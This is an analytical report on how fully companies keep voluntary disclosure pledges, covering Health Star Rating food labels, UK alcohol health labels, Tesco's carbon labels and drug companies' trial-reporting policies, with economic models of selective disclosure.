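Arnott's is harder to explain, because it had labelled only 83 of its 224 products in 2017, yet the labelled and unlabelled products both averaged 2.5 stars. Perhaps the company was partway through relabelling and had started with a mixture of products. By 2019 it was no longer an exception, as its labelled products scored 0.8 stars higher than the others. Similar averages at low coverage may therefore be little help in predicting how a company will treat the rest of its range.

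Coles, Woolworths and Aldi made about a quarter of the eligible products in the 2017 survey but more than half of those with the label. Jones and colleagues' 2018 paper gives their share as 54%, though its counts for the three chains add up to 2,387 of 4,348, or 55%. The chains' share was so large because they had very large own-brand ranges and labelled an above-average proportion of them, with 1,246 labelled products at Coles alone. The survey may exaggerate their share somewhat, because it takes place in the chains' own stores and will miss small manufacturers that sell only elsewhere.

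By 2019 the three chains had labelled 87% of their own-brand products, and all other companies had labelled 24%. Members of the Australian Food and Grocery Council had labelled 46%, and manufacturers outside the council had labelled 13%. The council is a trade association that publicly supported the scheme and sat on its advisory committee.

Overall uptake also depends on small companies. Shahid and colleagues list 31 companies with at least 80 eligible products each. If all 31 had labelled everything in 2019 and the smaller companies, which made 46% of the products, had changed nothing, uptake would have been 60%. Outside the 20 largest companies, uptake was 16% in both 2019 and 2023.

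No single explanation fits all the companies that displayed no stars on their products. Mondelēz and Peters Ice Cream, whose ranges averaged 1.0 and 1.4 stars in 2023, had little to gain from displaying their ratings. But the dairy company Lactalis displayed none either, and its average of 3.4 was the joint third-highest of the 20 companies. Arnott's had labelled most of its range despite an average of only 1.7. The surveys record only what is on the pack, so they can't establish a company's motive. Jones and colleagues (2024) argue that the cost of new packaging is not the main factor, because many companies left the stars off even when they redesigned packs to add a country-of-origin label.

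### Promises to label the whole range

Companies can commit to better nutrition without promising to label every product. *Inside our Food and Beverage Manufacturers Australia 2024* (Chan and Sacks, 2024) assessed the nutrition policies of Australia's 21 largest food and soft-drink manufacturers and found that most stated a commitment to improve nutrition. Food Environment Dashboard's *Food manufacturers*, which summarises the assessment, still lists a commitment to use the Health Star Rating on all relevant products among the actions the industry needs to take.

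The scheme's guidance allowed partial coverage, because it encouraged companies to use the label consistently across their range "and/or within product categories". A company that labelled all its cereals and none of its chocolate could reasonably say it had followed this advice.

Sanitarium, which makes the breakfast cereal Weet-Bix, made one of the broadest promises. When ministers approved the scheme, the company committed to using the stars across its entire range, according to Food & Drink Business' *Health star rating system gets the green light*. In 2019 it had the label on 79 of 82 eligible products (96%), slightly short of that promise. The products without the label had an average rating of 2.7 stars, compared with 4.3 for those with it.

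Woolworths announced at about the same time that it would adopt the ratings for its own-brand ranges, as Packaging News' *A healthy change to food packaging* reported. Woolworths states on a later web page, *Australia's healthiest own brands*, that it displays stars on all intended products in the "Woolworths Food Range". The George Institute's 2023 survey found them on 93% of Woolworths own-brand products. Both figures could be correct. The web page uses sales data up to June 2024, so Woolworths may have labelled the remaining products after the survey. The "Woolworths Food Range" may also exclude some of the company's own brands.

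Kellogg had already begun to put star labels on its cereals when Just Food reported the company's plan to add them to new snacks from June and then "across the rest of our range by the end of 2018". In the 2019 survey, 70 of 94 Kellogg's products (74%) had the label. Kellogg appears to have missed its deadline, unless the other 24 were old stock or outside the range it had in mind. Those 24 would have averaged 1.7 stars, half the average of the labelled products.

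Nestlé made a narrower promise that was easier to keep. It announced that all 52 of its cereals would have stars by April. Of these, 47 scored four stars or more and the other five scored 3.5, so the promise covered no food with a poor rating. For its other products, Nestlé said only that it would extend the labels further across its range in 2015. It could have kept that promise by labelling a few more foods, so leaving stars off its confectionery broke neither promise.

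### Voluntary labels in other countries

Companies have adopted other voluntary nutrition labels in much the same way. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan (2023), in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, reviewed 39 studies from ten countries, 24 of which measured uptake. They found that voluntary labels that help shoppers judge a food, such as stars or traffic lights, appeared on less than 35% of products. Retailers used these labels most, on their own brands. Manufacturers used them less and tended to label their healthier foods. In New Zealand, 92% of store-brand foods and 17% of other brands' foods had Health Stars by 2019.

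Companies were more willing to use labels that gave numbers without a rating, and put them on many unhealthy foods. In the United Kingdom, two years after both labels became available, the food industry's own label, which showed guideline daily amounts, was on 62% of products, and the traffic-light label was on 30%. Australia had a similar industry label, the Daily Intake Guide. A 2012 study found it on 66% of 728 foods that were high in energy and low in nutrients.

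The review is only partly independent of the George Institute's findings, because its uptake studies include the institute's 2018 paper and 71% of them are Australian. But it also includes a separate, larger study of 58,905 products in Australia and New Zealand between 2013 and 2019, which found stars on fewer than 15% of low-scoring foods and more than 35% of high-scoring ones. The review's label studies came from only a few countries, so their results may not hold for voluntary schemes elsewhere.

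Studies that compared labelled and unlabelled foods by measures other than star ratings had mixed results. In New Zealand, foods with stars contained less saturated fat, sugar and sodium than other foods, but more energy per gram. Another study found that nutrient-poor and ultra-processed foods were more likely than nutritious ones to display the stars. These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence of selective labelling, because a food can earn a good star rating and still be unhealthy by another measure. In 2023, for example, McCain's fully labelled range averaged 3.6 stars, but The George Institute classified 88% of its products as ultra-processed.

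## How complete are pledges on alcohol labels, carbon labels and drug trials?

In 2014, nearly four in five alcoholic drinks in British shops carried the health information the industry had promised, though often in small print. Tesco pledged to put carbon labels on its whole range but had labelled about 1% of it when it gave up. Large drug companies publish results for most of the patient trials behind their new medicines, but many of their policies leave out whole categories of trial.

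### Health information on alcohol

The Public Health Responsibility Deal was a set of voluntary agreements between government and industry in England, starting in 2011. Under its labelling pledge, drinks companies promised that by December 2013 the labels of over 80% of products on shelves would show the number of alcohol units, the official guidelines on lower-risk drinking, and a warning about drinking during pregnancy. The warning could be a sentence or a small logo of a pregnant woman with a line across it.

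The pledge covered uptake across the whole market, so no single company could keep or break it. A company could sign, label none of its own products, and still share the credit if enough others labelled theirs. By August 2014 the pledge had 99 signatories, including all the major supermarkets.

The scope clause had two versions. The government's version counted products on shelf. The Portman Group, a non-profit funded by alcohol companies, described the target in its guidance as 80% of containers "measured, by volume" in shops. If that meant the volume sold, one popular lager would count for more than hundreds of obscure wines. Both audits discussed below counted products.

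In June 2012 the industry put its compliance at over 60%, according to The Retail Bulletin's *Alcohol companies on track to deliver health labelling pledge*. Osborne Clarke's *Drink ad watchdog warns of looming booze label deadline* reported that the Portman Group planned to hire an outside contractor for the final check and have samples collected by January 2014. The contractor, Campden BRI, examined more than 500 products from supermarkets and off-licences and found all three items on 79.3% of them. The trade magazine Harpers reported that the government congratulated the industry on reaching its target. The Drinks Business quoted Henry Ashworth, who ran the Portman Group and chaired the Responsibility Deal's alcohol network, calling the result "a phenomenal achievement".

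The measured coverage of 79.3% missed the target of over 80% by about four products in a sample of 500. Even if Campden BRI had picked the products at random, the margin of error would have been about 3.5 percentage points either way, so true coverage could have been slightly above or below the target.

An independent study produced almost the same figure. Petticrew, Douglas and colleagues (2014), in *Health information on alcoholic beverage containers*, read the labels of 156 products from the UK's 100 best-selling alcohol brands. They included brands whether or not the producer had signed the pledge, because its wording suggested that it applied to all products.

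| | Industry audit | Independent study |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for by | Portman Group | Department of Health |
| Sample | More than 500 products from a range of shops | 156 products from the 100 best-selling brands |
| All three items present | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| Test of clarity | 57.1% met best practice | Measured type, colour and logo size, with no pass mark |

Signatories made 115 of the 156 products, and 86.1% of those had all three items, compared with 53.7% of other companies' products. Signatories would have passed 80% on this measure if the pledge had covered only their own drinks, but it covered all drinks on shelves, including those made by companies that had not signed.

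The pledge also required the information to be clear. Campden BRI found that only 57.1% of products met best practice for grouping the information and making it clear, so more than a quarter of the drinks it counted as having all three items fell short on presentation. Petticrew and colleagues relied on the 57.1% industry figure when they concluded that the pledge "has not been met in full".

Petticrew and colleagues concede that clarity is difficult to assess, but their measurements suggest that unclear labels were a real problem. The drinking guidelines were in type averaging 8.17 points, while 10 or 11 is best for legibility. Companies used 27 colour combinations, including dark green on light green, and 79% of the warnings were on the back. The industry could reasonably object that best practice is a higher standard than "clear". The Portman Group's guidance encouraged companies to print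 the health information at least as large as the main text on the label, but did not require it.

Nearly all the products (95%) had a pregnancy warning, but the logos averaged about 6 mm across, and the most common colour was grey. European guidance on chemical labels sets a minimum of 10 mm by 10 mm for comparable symbols. The logos were smallest on wine, at 5.1 mm compared with 7.1 mm on beer and cider, although women in the UK are more likely to drink wine than beer.

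It is also unclear how much of the labelling resulted from this pledge. On a like-for-like basis, Campden BRI found that pregnancy warnings had risen from 18% of products in 2008 to 91%, and drinking guidelines from 6% to 75%. But the industry had already agreed with the government in 2007 to label products voluntarily, and had largely carried out that agreement by the time the Responsibility Deal began.

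Coverage later rose further. SLR's *Alcohol health labelling guidance achieves near 100% uptake* describes a Portman Group review of 500 products from top brands. Over 99% had a pregnancy warning, 96% gave the unit content and 86% gave the drinking guideline. Presentation still lagged behind coverage, as only 74% set the information apart in a box.

Calorie information was not one of the three promised items. *Alcohol free?*, an analysis of UK and Scottish obesity policy, reports that the Portman Group, an industry body, found calorie labels on fewer than half of drinks (47%) in 2021 and presented this as evidence that voluntary labelling was working. The group's chief executive also asked the government to drop compulsory labelling from a planned consultation.

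### Tesco's carbon labels

In January 2007 Tesco's chief executive, Sir Terry Leahy, pledged to develop a programme to put a carbon label on every product the supermarket sold. The label would show the greenhouse gas emissions from making, transporting, using and disposing of the product. RetailWire's *Tesco's Big Green Plans Labeled a Failure* puts the number of products at more than 50,000, while Packaging Gateway's *Tesco ditches carbon labelling plan* puts it at 70,000.

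Tesco started carbon labelling in May 2008 with 20 own-brand items: detergents, orange juice, potatoes and light bulbs. It had labelled about 500 products when it announced the end of the scheme in 2012. That is 1% of the lower estimate of its range and 0.7% of the higher one. At roughly 125 labels a year, labelling 50,000 products would have taken 400 years, even if Tesco had never changed a recipe or supplier.

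The calculations were slow because much of the information lay outside the company. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesco tries out carbon labels* gives the example of a jar of peanut butter, whose full footprint might include fertiliser for the peanuts, the energy to boil them, moulding the jar and printing the label. Tesco did calculate precise figures for some products, such as 260 grams for a 250 ml serving of its orange juice from concentrate. A Health Star Rating is much easier to work out because most of the figures it needs are already on the packet.

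Tesco told The Grocer that each product took "a minimum of several months' work" and that the scheme was too expensive, though the magazine did not report a cost per product. Helen Fleming, Tesco's climate change director, said the company had expected other retailers to follow quickly and give the label "critical mass", but they had not.

A carbon figure is hard to use on its own, so many products need labels before any one label is much use. A shopper who sees 260 grams on one carton of juice needs to know whether the next carton is higher or lower. According to Foodservice Footprint's *Tesco carbon labels come unstuck*, a common criticism was that too few products had labels for people to compare them. A company that labels 1% of its range therefore provides less than 1% of the benefit of labelling everything, unless it concentrates its labels in a few categories.

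However, cost does not fully explain the gap. Tesco had researched about 1,100 products, more than twice as many as it labelled, so it had already done the expensive part for the other 600. Some may have been waiting for approval or new packaging, but Tesco may also have preferred not to display some of the results. The published totals don't show which products Tesco researched but left unlabelled, so the reason remains unclear.

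Other companies had similar difficulties. The Co-operative Group researched 15 products with a tool it had developed with Manchester University and decided that the method was impractical for mass use. PepsiCo was also disappointed by the uptake but said it would continue. Its Walkers cheese and onion crisps had been the first product with the label, in 2007, and research on them had shown that only 30% of their emissions came from activities PepsiCo directly controlled. The company responded with a programme to educate its suppliers, so the work could be useful even when few shoppers read the label.

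Tesco also withdrew less abruptly than some headlines implied. A spokeswoman told Packaging Gateway that the company was phasing out the labels but would keep using them on approved products. Foodservice Footprint's *No surprise that Tesco ditches carbon label* reported that the Carbon Trust, which ran the label, said it was working with Tesco on several more. Tesco could argue that it had kept its word, because Leahy had originally pledged to develop a programme, but it had clearly abandoned the aim of covering its whole range.

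### Which trials drug companies promise to report

Drug companies' promises are closer to those of AI developers, because they concern the results of safety and effectiveness tests. A company can disclose a clinical trial at four levels of detail. It can register the trial, which makes public only that the trial exists and how it works. It can publish summary results. It can release the clinical study report, which is prepared for regulators and can run to several thousand pages. It can also give researchers access to individual patients' data, with privacy safeguards.

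*Pharmaceutical companies' policies on access to trial data, results, and methods* (Goldacre, Lane and colleagues, 2017) examined what 42 companies promised at each level. The sample consisted of 23 of the 25 largest companies by sales and 19 smaller ones. At least three researchers independently read each company's public policies as of April 2016, then agreed on how to classify them. The policies totalled 527 pages across all companies.

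Of the 23 large companies, 22 promised to publish summary results. But 17 included past trials, and their promises typically went back only to 2005, which excluded most trials of drugs in current use. Eighteen included phase IV trials, which companies run after a drug is on the market. Only six covered drugs that no regulator had approved, or "off-label" uses, in which doctors prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose.

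The pledges covered even fewer trials as the promised disclosure became more detailed. Twenty-one of the large companies promised some access to clinical study reports, but only two included trials of unapproved drugs and off-label uses. Twenty-two offered access to patient data, but only GlaxoSmithKline included those trials. Saying that nearly all large companies share their data would be true but would hide how few trials some of them had agreed to share.

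The table shows the policies of nine companies. Its last two columns show whether a policy covered both phase IV trials and trials of unapproved drugs.

| Company | Summary results promised from | Within 12 months of the trial's end | Summary results include these trials | Patient data include these trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlaxoSmithKline | 2004 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Novartis | 2005 | Yes | Yes | No |
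| Roche | 2013 | No | Yes | No |
| Novo Nordisk | 2005 | Yes | No | No |
| AstraZeneca | 2004 | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Pfizer | 2008 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Merck | 2008 | No | No | No |
| Sanofi | No date given | No | No | No |
| Gilead | No promise | – | – | – |

These are promises, and a company could publish more or less than its policy required. Eleven companies told Goldacre and colleagues that they did more than they had publicly promised, but outsiders can't hold a company to a commitment it keeps private. Novo Nordisk, for example, considered every request for data, including those outside its stated scope, but did not advertise this because it did not want to encourage such requests.

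Off-label trials are an important omission because doctors often prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, and several companies have paid large fines for illegally promoting such uses. Patients who take a drug this way may be relying on trials that the company never promised to publish.

Some exclusions were easy to miss. Bristol-Myers Squibb promised to submit "all phase III and IV clinical trials" to journals, but elsewhere limited its other transparency commitments to approved products and uses, and to trials that ended after 2008. Lundbeck promised clinical study reports for products approved in Europe and the US. Read literally, that promise excludes a drug approved only in Europe. AstraZeneca promised to publish the results for a discontinued drug within a year of announcing its decision to stop. Since the company chooses when to stop, it could postpone the decision on a disappointing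 drug and withhold the results without breaking its promise.

Goldacre and colleagues sent each company their classification of its policy, and 23 replied. The replies contained more than 300 objections, but the researchers changed only seven of 1,806 classifications. Four companies said they would change their policies as a result. The researchers also drafted a model policy with blanks for the trial phases, countries and dates it covers, and for whether it includes unapproved drugs and uses, so a company that filled it in would have to state its exclusions.

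Drug companies that belonged to a trade association were more likely to have made any pledge on trial disclosure. *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* covers the 50 largest companies by 2015 prescription sales. Of the 30 that belonged to the main European or American association, 26 had a public statement on disclosing trial information, compared with none of the other 20.

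### How the Good Pharma Scorecard counts trials

The research group Bioethics International launched the Good Pharma Scorecard in 2015 to check whether companies disclose their trials. The scorecard's denominator comes from a regulator's files, so a company can't improve its score by pledging to disclose less.

In *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices*, Miller, Ross and colleagues (2019) examined the trials behind drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2015. The FDA publishes its reviews of the evidence when it approves a drug. The researchers used these reviews to list the trials behind each application, then searched for each trial in public registries and medical journals. This let them count a trial as missing if the company had never registered it, which an auditor who started from the registry could not have done.

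Twelve of the 20 largest drug companies had new drugs approved that year. Their 19 applications relied on 674 trials, and the researchers analysed 628 of them. They left out trials that had finished less than a year earlier or had ended before anyone enrolled, and programmes that gave patients early access to a drug.

They then calculated disclosure separately for all trials and for trials in patients. The trials excluded from the second group are mostly in healthy volunteers, and are usually small early studies of how the body handles a drug. The table gives the share of trials whose results were public in some form, for the median drug.

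| Time after FDA approval | Trials in patients | All trials |
|---|---|---|
| At approval | 60% | 29% |
| 30 days | 76% | 41% |
| 3 months | 80% | 50% |
| 6 months | 95% | 55% |
| 12 months | 100% | 63% |

Doctors can prescribe a drug as soon as it is approved, so the first row may matter more to them than the last. The medians also don't show how many drugs had trials without public results. Six months after approval, only 42% of the drugs had public results for every trial in patients, and only 11% had them for every trial of any kind.

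Patient trials have become more transparent. For drugs approved in 2012, the median share of patient trials with public results about a year after approval was 87%. It was 96% for 2014 approvals, according to Bioethics International, and 100% for 2015 approvals. Pharmafile's *Clinical trial transparency research reveals progress, but more to be done* reported that the median for all trials rose only from 65% to 68% between the 2012 and 2014 approvals. It then fell to 63% for 2015 approvals. The company rankings count patient trials but give no separate weight to the figure for all trials. Companies may have concentrated on the trials that affected their ranking, but many people also consider trials in healthy volunteers less important to publish.

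A denominator based on FDA files leaves out trials of drugs that failed in testing, because those drugs are never approved. It also leaves out Phase IV trials, which take place after approval. Novo Nordisk could therefore score 100% in 2019 even though Goldacre and colleagues had found that its policy excluded unapproved drugs. Both results can be correct because the two studies measured different sets of trials.

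### Results by company

In the 2019 edition, a company's overall score was the average of three scores: one for disclosing trials in patients, one for complying with the 2007 US law that requires companies to register many trials and report their results, and one for sharing patient data. The first two editions did not score data sharing, so their results are not strictly comparable with those of later editions.

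| Edition | Year of FDA approval | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2012 | GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer disclosed every trial for at least one drug; Gilead disclosed 21% for its HIV drug Stribild |
| 2017 | 2014 | Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi scored 100% |
| 2019 | 2015 | Novo Nordisk and Roche scored 100%; the lowest score was 47% |
| 2021 | 2016 and 2017 | The median was 95% for large companies and 59% for others |

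Sanofi's results show how much a company's score can depend on which of its drugs were approved in a given year. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Some Pharma Companies Have Fallen Below Legal and Ethical Standards* named Sanofi in 2015 for disclosing few of the trials of Aubagio, its multiple sclerosis drug. The magazine's *Johnson & Johnson, Sanofi Top the 2017 Good Pharma Scorecard* (2017) then put it joint first out of 11. Sanofi may have improved, but the second score was based on different drugs and did not show whether the company had published the missing Aubagio trials. The 21% that BioEdge reported for Gilead also covered only one drug.

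By 2019 the median company scored 92%. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Score* (2019) listed Novartis, Merck, Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer behind the two leaders. These companies are among the largest in the industry, so they are unrepresentative. Axson, Mello and colleagues added smaller companies for the 2021 edition and found them much less open (*Clinical trial transparency and data sharing among biopharmaceutical companies*, 2021). The smaller companies had a median score of 20% for data sharing and 57% for legally required reporting, compared with 100% on both for large companies. Seven of the 42 companies met every measure, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

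### When companies could correct their scores

In February 2018, before publication, Miller and colleagues sent each of the 12 companies the data behind its assessment, but not its ranking. Each company had 30 days to correct errors or improve its data-sharing policy.

The data-sharing score had five equal parts. A company needed to register the relevant trials, offer both the data and the documents needed to understand them, and explain how to request them. It also needed to report each year how many requests it had received and granted, and to set a deadline for making the data available. Some companies had promised to share data only after a journal published the trial, so without a deadline they could avoid sharing by never publishing.

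Three companies met the whole standard before the 30 days and four met it afterwards, while the median score rose from 63% to 80%. AstraZeneca agreed to report on requests each year, Novartis added deadlines, and Gilead greatly expanded its policy, though the researchers could not confirm that Gilead was responding to them. Six of the nine companies that had originally fallen short made no changes, and two of all 12 companies still had no data-sharing policy.

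This suggests that showing companies their results can help, at least when the remedy is easy. The companies changed their policies, which can be rewritten in a month, but those changes did not in themselves make any missing trial results public. There was also no comparison group, so some companies might have changed their policies anyway. Smaller companies were less responsive when Axson and colleagues offered them a similar opportunity.

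### Different gaps

In all three cases, market coverage was lower because some companies stayed out. Drinks companies that had not signed the pledge labelled far fewer of their products than signatories did, other supermarkets did not join Tesco in carbon labelling, and large drug companies outside the trade associations made no public commitment.

Participants fell short of their pledges to different degrees. Most of an alcohol warning can be identical on every bottle, so adding it to another product costs little and doesn't make one brand look worse than another. That may be why the industry came so close to 80% and the argument shifted to whether the labels were legible. Tesco had to research each product separately, and its coverage never came close to what it had promised.

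Drug companies already have the results when a trial ends, so the cost of obtaining them can't explain a refusal to publish. Their policies exclude some trials from the outset, so a company can follow its policy in full and still leave those results unpublished. None of these studies measured selectivity, the gap between coverage by count and coverage by harm. Measuring it for drugs would require the results of failed or abandoned trials, which are among those most likely to be missing from both the companies' promises and the FDA's approval files.

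## Why do companies leave some products out?

Economic theory suggests that companies should disclose the quality of almost everything they sell, even when no law requires it. If buyers know that a company could reveal a product's quality, they take its silence as a bad sign, so only the maker of the worst product has nothing to gain from a label. Economists call this unravelling.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom imagines a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can withhold facts but can't lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can check them or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom shows that a buyer who understands the salesman's motives will assume anything he leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing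 everything that matters to the buyer.

### Five boxes of muesli

Suppose five companies each sell one muesli, with qualities from 1 to 5, and shoppers will pay $1 a box for each point of quality. They know this range but can't tell which muesli is which, so without labels they pay the average, $3, for any of them.

The maker of the best muesli can raise its price to $5 by adding a label. The other four then have an average quality of 2.5, so the maker of the quality-4 muesli gets only $2.50 for a box worth $4, and it adds a label too. The remaining three average 2, so the maker of the quality-3 muesli also has a reason to add one. The last two average 1.5, and the maker of the better one adds a label as well. Shoppers can work out that the only unlabeled muesli has a quality of 1, so its maker gets $1 with or without a label.

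Suppose each label costs 60 cents a box. The three best mueslis still earn more with a label, but the quality-2 muesli would bring in $1.40 with one and $1.50 without, so its maker leaves the label off and coverage is 60%. In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) credit this result to Grossman and Hart and to Jovanovic, who showed that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some quality threshold disclose.

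The threshold depends on what shoppers believe. If they assume the worst of every unlabelled muesli and pay only $1, the quality-2 maker does better to add a label, and coverage rises to 80%. That leaves only the quality-1 muesli unlabelled, which confirms the shoppers' belief. The belief that unlabelled mueslis average 1.5 is also self-fulfilling, because it leads two makers to leave off the label, and their mueslis do average 1.5. Two markets with the same products and costs could therefore settle at different levels of coverage.

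Shoppers might also draw no conclusion from a missing label and keep paying $3 for every unlabelled muesli. The quality-3 muesli would then earn $2.40 with a label and $3 without, so only the best two would have labels and coverage would be 40%. Even if labels were free, the quality-3 maker would have no reason to add one, because it would get $3 either way.

| What shoppers pay for an unlabelled muesli | Cost of a label | Qualities with a label | Coverage |
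|---|---|---|---|
| The average of those still unlabelled | Nothing | 5, 4, 3, 2 and possibly 1 | 80% or 100% |
| The average of those still unlabelled | 60 cents | 5, 4, 3 | 60% |
| $1, the value of the worst | 60 cents | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 80% |
| $3, the average of all five | 60 cents | 5, 4 | 40% |

At 60% coverage, shoppers pay $3 in total for one box of each of the two unlabelled mueslis, which is what the boxes are worth. At 40% coverage, they pay $9 for three boxes worth $6. A gap that results only from cost may therefore do little harm. Dranove and Jin report Jovanovic's conclusion that compulsory disclosure is excessive in that case, because society pays for labels worth less than they cost.

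### Do buyers treat silence as a bad sign?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a two-player game. The sender had private information and could reveal it or keep quiet. The receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs.

Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. In the muesli market, these receivers would pay a price somewhere between the true average of what remains and $3.

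Shoppers rarely get that kind of feedback. Someone who buys an unlabelled biscuit doesn't normally find out later how many stars it would have had, so shoppers could stay too trusting for years. But they have information that players in a simple game lack. They can read the nutrition panel, and most people suspect that chocolate is unhealthy even without a star rating.

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, found evidence of partial unravelling in a real market. The US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made nutrition labels, previously voluntary, mandatory on most foods. Mathios combined label data for salad dressings with supermarket checkout data from before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the higher-fat ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, so even a shopper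 who correctly guessed that they were fattier than the rest couldn't tell which had the most fat. Sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly after the law required them to be labelled.

This shows that shoppers had lacked useful information without the labels, but not that they had been naive. In the muesli market with 60% coverage, shoppers make no mistake on average, yet a compulsory label would cut the price of the worst muesli from $1.50 to $1 and raise the price of the quality-2 muesli to $2. If shoppers were naive, they would have been overpaying for both, so both prices would fall. A better test of naivety is therefore what happens to the less fatty dressings that also had no label before the law.

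Cooking oil came closer to full unravelling. In *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice*, Mathios studied sales at 20 stores of a New York State supermarket chain during seven separate weeks between October 1992 and October 1994. Nearly all the oils had nutrition labels before the law required them. Every oil contains about 14 grams of fat per serving, but some have more saturated fat than others, and even the makers of those oils had disclosed it. Canola oil producers had spent years advertising their oil as low in saturated fat, which may have taught shoppers to look for the figure.

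The law also stopped oil makers from printing health claims, such as a statement linking low saturated fat to a healthier heart. Shoppers then moved towards oils with more saturated fat, even though the amounts were still on the labels. Some had apparently relied on the claims to understand what the numbers meant. Dranove and Jin point out that unravelling can fail if buyers don't notice or understand the information.

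Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. If a salesman knows ten facts of a similar kind and the buyer can take in three, the salesman will report the three most favourable. A careful buyer will assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, and so isn't fooled, but never learns the details.

### When silence has more than one meaning

Buyers have less reason to be suspicious of a seller's silence if some sellers have nothing to disclose. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers don't know the quality of their own goods, sellers of poor goods can keep quiet and be mistaken for these uninformed sellers. The same reasoning applies to a company that knows a product's quality but can't fit a label on the packet.

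Suppose there are ten mueslis, two at each quality level from 1 to 5, and one of each pair comes in a packet too small for a label. Labels are free, shoppers make no mistakes, and they pay $1 per point of quality. The five small packets have an average quality of 3. If the makers of the larger quality-1 and quality-2 packets also leave off labels, the seven unlabelled mueslis have an average quality of about 2.6. Shoppers will pay about $2.60 for any of them, so the quality-2 maker would lose about 60 cents a packet by adding a label. Only three of the five companies that could label their muesli will do so. Without the small packets raising the average, the quality-2 maker would add a label too.

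A company can also avoid gathering information that it would have to disclose. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that if gathering information is expensive, a duty to disclose it may lead sellers to gather less. For example, a drug company that had to publish every finding about side effects might run fewer studies of them.

Sellers with the best ratings sometimes choose not to disclose them. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites a study by Luca and Smith which found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. A famous school may feel that it doesn't need to advertise its rank. Another study found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants rated slightly lower did, to stand out from worse ones. This pattern doesn't seem to be common with Health Stars, since five-star foods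 are the most likely to show their rating.

A company with a good rating may also worry about losing it. Dranove and Jin note that a seller may not disclose a high score today if doing so would oblige it to disclose a lower one later. The Health Star formula changed in 2020, so a food company could reasonably fear that a four-star product would drop to three. In other markets, every seller prefers not to disclose. Dranove and Jin's example is cigarettes, where a company that advertised its brand as less harmful would remind customers that all cigarettes are harmful.

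### When one company sells the whole range

So far each muesli has had a different maker, but food companies usually sell many products. If one company owned all five mueslis, and shoppers knew their average quality, it could sell one box of each for $15 in total without any labels. Labelling only the best would raise its price to $5 but lower the price of the other four to $2.50 each, so the total would still be $15. Any label that cost money would reduce the company's profit, so it would label none. If five separate companies faced the same 60-cent cost, three or four of them would label their muesli.

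Dranove and Jin say that unravelling can happen even with a single seller, because it comes from buyers' suspicion, not from competition. This is consistent with the example. A seller can gain by proving that its overall quality is high if buyers don't already know it, but shoppers in the example already know the average quality of the whole range.

The company has a strong reason to be selective if shoppers are naive. If they keep paying $3 for any unlabelled muesli, labelling the best two would bring in $16.80 after the cost of the labels, compared with only $12 for labelling all five.

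A label can also shift sales between a company's own products. Suppose Alder Foods makes a profit of $1 on each box of its healthy muesli and $1.50 on each box of its sugary one. After it puts stars on the healthy muesli, it sells an extra 1,000 boxes, but 600 of them replace boxes of the sugary one. Alder Foods gains $1,000 on one muesli and loses $900 on the other, so it is only $100 better off. A rival that sold only healthy muesli would keep the whole $1,000. If 700 of the extra boxes had replaced sugary ones, Alder Foods would have lost $50 by adding the label.

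Companies also face some pressure to include more products. Shoppers who are used to seeing stars on a company's cereals may be more likely to notice that its biscuits have none.

### Promises for show

A company may make a pledge mainly because the announcement will look good. Organisation researchers call it decoupling when a company adopts a policy that outsiders expect but carries on its everyday work as before. Ministers, investors and journalists can praise the announcement immediately, and few of them will later check how many products in supermarkets carry the label.

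A company may leave some products out even if the director who signed the pledge intends to keep it. Brand managers who have sales targets and no budget for new packaging may keep putting the work off.

A pledge made for show should have little effect on any product, good or bad. A company that wants to hide poor scores will instead label only its better products. A company can also have both motives, because a few well-chosen labels make it easier to claim that it is keeping its pledge.

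Tesco researched about 1,100 products before it gave up on carbon labels, which doesn't fit the idea of a promise made only for show. The alcohol pledge fits better, because some signatories may have promised little more than they were already doing under the industry's earlier agreement. By contrast, some drug companies reported doing more than they had promised.

### Innocent explanations

Companies can have practical reasons for leaving a label off. Keaney and colleagues found that stars were missing from 39% of five-star foods, where a company has no bad score to hide, and from 84% of half-star foods. If practical obstacles explain all the missing labels on five-star foods and are equally common among half-star foods, they would account for 39 of those 84 percentage points, and the other 45 would need a different explanation.

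| Explanation | Where labels should be missing | Should the gap widen as scores fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging cycles | Packs that the company has not yet redesigned | No |
| Small packs | Sweets, gum and single servings | Yes overall, but not among packs of the same size |
| Imports | Foods in packaging made for another country | Only if imported foods have lower scores |
| Recipe changes | Foods that are about to change | Yes, but only until the new recipe is on sale |
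| Cost per item | Slow-selling foods and small companies' products | Only if low-scoring foods sell less or gain less from a label |

A company may save money by waiting until it next redesigns a pack before adding stars, but this delay doesn't seem to fully explain why many foods still lack them. A company that redesigned a quarter of its packs each year would finish in four years. The Health Star scheme began in 2014, yet the share of foods with stars was no higher in 2023 than in 2021. New and updated foods should also be more likely to have stars than other foods, because many of them need new packaging anyway. The study of these foods found stars on only 24.2%, although its sample was different.

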